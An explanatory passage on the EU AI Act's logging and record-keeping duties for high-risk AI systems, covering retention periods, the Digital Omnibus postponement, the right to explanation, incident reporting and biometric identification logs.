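The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Providers must keep their technical documentation available for ten years, so it may long outlast the logs.

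These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them days before. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop could go on logging a single word.

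Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require logs to contain the reasons for a decision. But Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions involving high-risk AI systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company that logs only outcomes could satisfy the wording of Article 12 and still have only the outcome to work from when it writes the explanation.

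Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice, under which developers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a developer that keeps fewer records would have less to report, because it could reconstruct less of what happened.

The Act is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. If the system wrongly matches an innocent person, an investigator can examine the image that led to the mistake. But if it fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log is the same as if that person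 had never walked past the camera. Keeping every image would preserve evidence of the missed match, but it would also create a record of everyone who walked past.
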